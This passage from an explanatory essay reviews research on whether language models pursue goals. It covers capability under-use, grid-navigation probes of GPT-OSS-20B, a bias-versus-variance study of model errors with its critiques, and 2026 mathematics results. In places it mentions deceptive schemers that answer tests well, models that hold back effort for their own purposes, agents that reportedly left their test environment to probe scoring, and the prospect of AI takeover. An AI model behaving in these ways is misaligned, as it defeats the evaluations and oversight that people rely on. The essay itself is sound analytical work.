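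Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Each took fewer measurements when it needed the block heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, although it wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it to full use of its abilities.

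The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about them. The score did not simply follow ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, yet did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. This is some evidence that a skilled model does not automatically apply its full skill to a task. But eight models are too few to establish a trend, and they date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept making up the environment's replies.

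Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal given in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it might measure a block only once because it was faithfully following that training. Its low score would then show a conflict between two aims. The same would be true of an AI that was saving its effort for a purpose of its own.

For this reason, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant difference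 in its performance. The model therefore passed a test that resembles Yudkowsky's test of different starting points.

They then added a key. When the goal lay behind a locked door, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. A planner that aimed only to reach the goal square would have no reason to prefer the route with the key. The model may have learned from its training text that keys are for picking up. That would be the kind of habit that Belrose and Pope expect to find instead of a single goal.

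Arghal and colleagues tried to work out from the network's internal activity where the model took itself and the goal to be. They recovered a rough map and plans several moves long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. They could recover more about the layout and later moves from activity before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move from activity afterwards.

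This is closer to evidence of pursuit than any count of successes, because it concerns what the model might be using to choose its moves. But researchers can sometimes extract information from a network that the network doesn't use. Someone had also just typed in the goal that the map contained, so the map doesn't indicate what the model would aim for without instructions. None of these studies tests Yudkowsky's prediction that a capable AI will roughly multiply how much it values an outcome by how likely that outcome is.

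### Errors that point in one direction

One might also ask how models fail. An AI with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way again and again, while an AI with no stable goal should go wrong differently each time. Hägele and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used a standard piece of statistics to tell these apart:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose two kitchen scales each weigh a 1,000-gram bag of flour several times. One always shows 1,010 grams, and the other shows 990 half the time and 1,010 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first scale's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0 and it counts as perfectly coherent, even though it is always wrong. The second's error is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. Coherence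 in this sense is different from the coherence of someone whose trades don't undo one another.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

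Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty might explain the result. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them, doesn't settle whether their conclusion is right. Their comparison of attempts at the *same* question partly answers this objection. The longer attempts showed more error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Differences between questions can't explain this finding, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already become confused.

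The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Variance accounted for a smaller share of their error on easy questions and tended to account for a larger share on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

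In their blog post about the paper, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) wrote that incoherence, rather than systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures on harder tasks. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that incoherence's share of error is little evidence of how dangerous a model is. By this measure, a rock is highly coherent, and a model with tiny bias and only slightly larger variance is highly incoherent even though it is almost always right.

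The objection is sound. A more capable model can have higher error-incoherence and still act more consistently. Suppose a small model has an average squared error of 100, with 80 from bias and 20 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, has risen from 20% to 80%, but the variance itself has fallen from 20 to 8. By ordinary standards, the larger model reaches the intended outcome more reliably. Error-incoherence describes only the failures that remain, which may become both rarer and more random.

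A model can be biased without pursuing a wrong goal. A student who always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistently wrong, but not because of a wrong goal. RobertM also complained that the paper more or less assumes away deceptive schemers, which would deliberately give good answers on tests like these. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, so they could learn little about what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. They say they worry that bias from a badly chosen objective would then come to dominate as models improve. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which had left their test environment seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

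Operators can often reduce a model's variance without changing the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that an agent acting in the world usually can't try something 32 times and average the results. But it can check a calculation or test a program before relying on it. An operator who adds such checks makes the whole system act more consistently toward its target, whether or not the target is good.

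### Theorem provers after 2026

Yudkowsky had conceded more about mathematics than about any other field, since he and Ngo both thought a superhuman but narrow theorem prover might be possible. By 2026 AI had become very good at mathematics, but not through narrow theorem provers.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

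A proof in Lean is just what Yudkowsky's imaginary aliens wanted. But GPT-6 Astra is the general model that OpenAI offers through ChatGPT, not a narrow prover. OpenAI also classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Outsiders can't yet test what else the model behind the 722 manuscripts can do.

This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that a system with great skill in one field would, by default, have many other skills. He had said on the first day that future systems built by the usual methods were extremely liable to generalise from any sufficiently superhuman skill to taking over the world, though perhaps more slowly if the skill was theorem proving. The results of 2026 support his claim about generality much better than his claim about takeover. They also partly reflect what companies sell, since a company whose customers want one assistant for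 everything will train a general model even if a narrow prover could do the mathematics just as well.

The safe AI mathematician that both men thought possible remains largely untested. To test it, someone would have to train a system on formal mathematics alone until it matched the general models at mathematics, then measure how much further training it needed to do anything else. If it needed very little, mathematics would be closer to Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars than he supposed.
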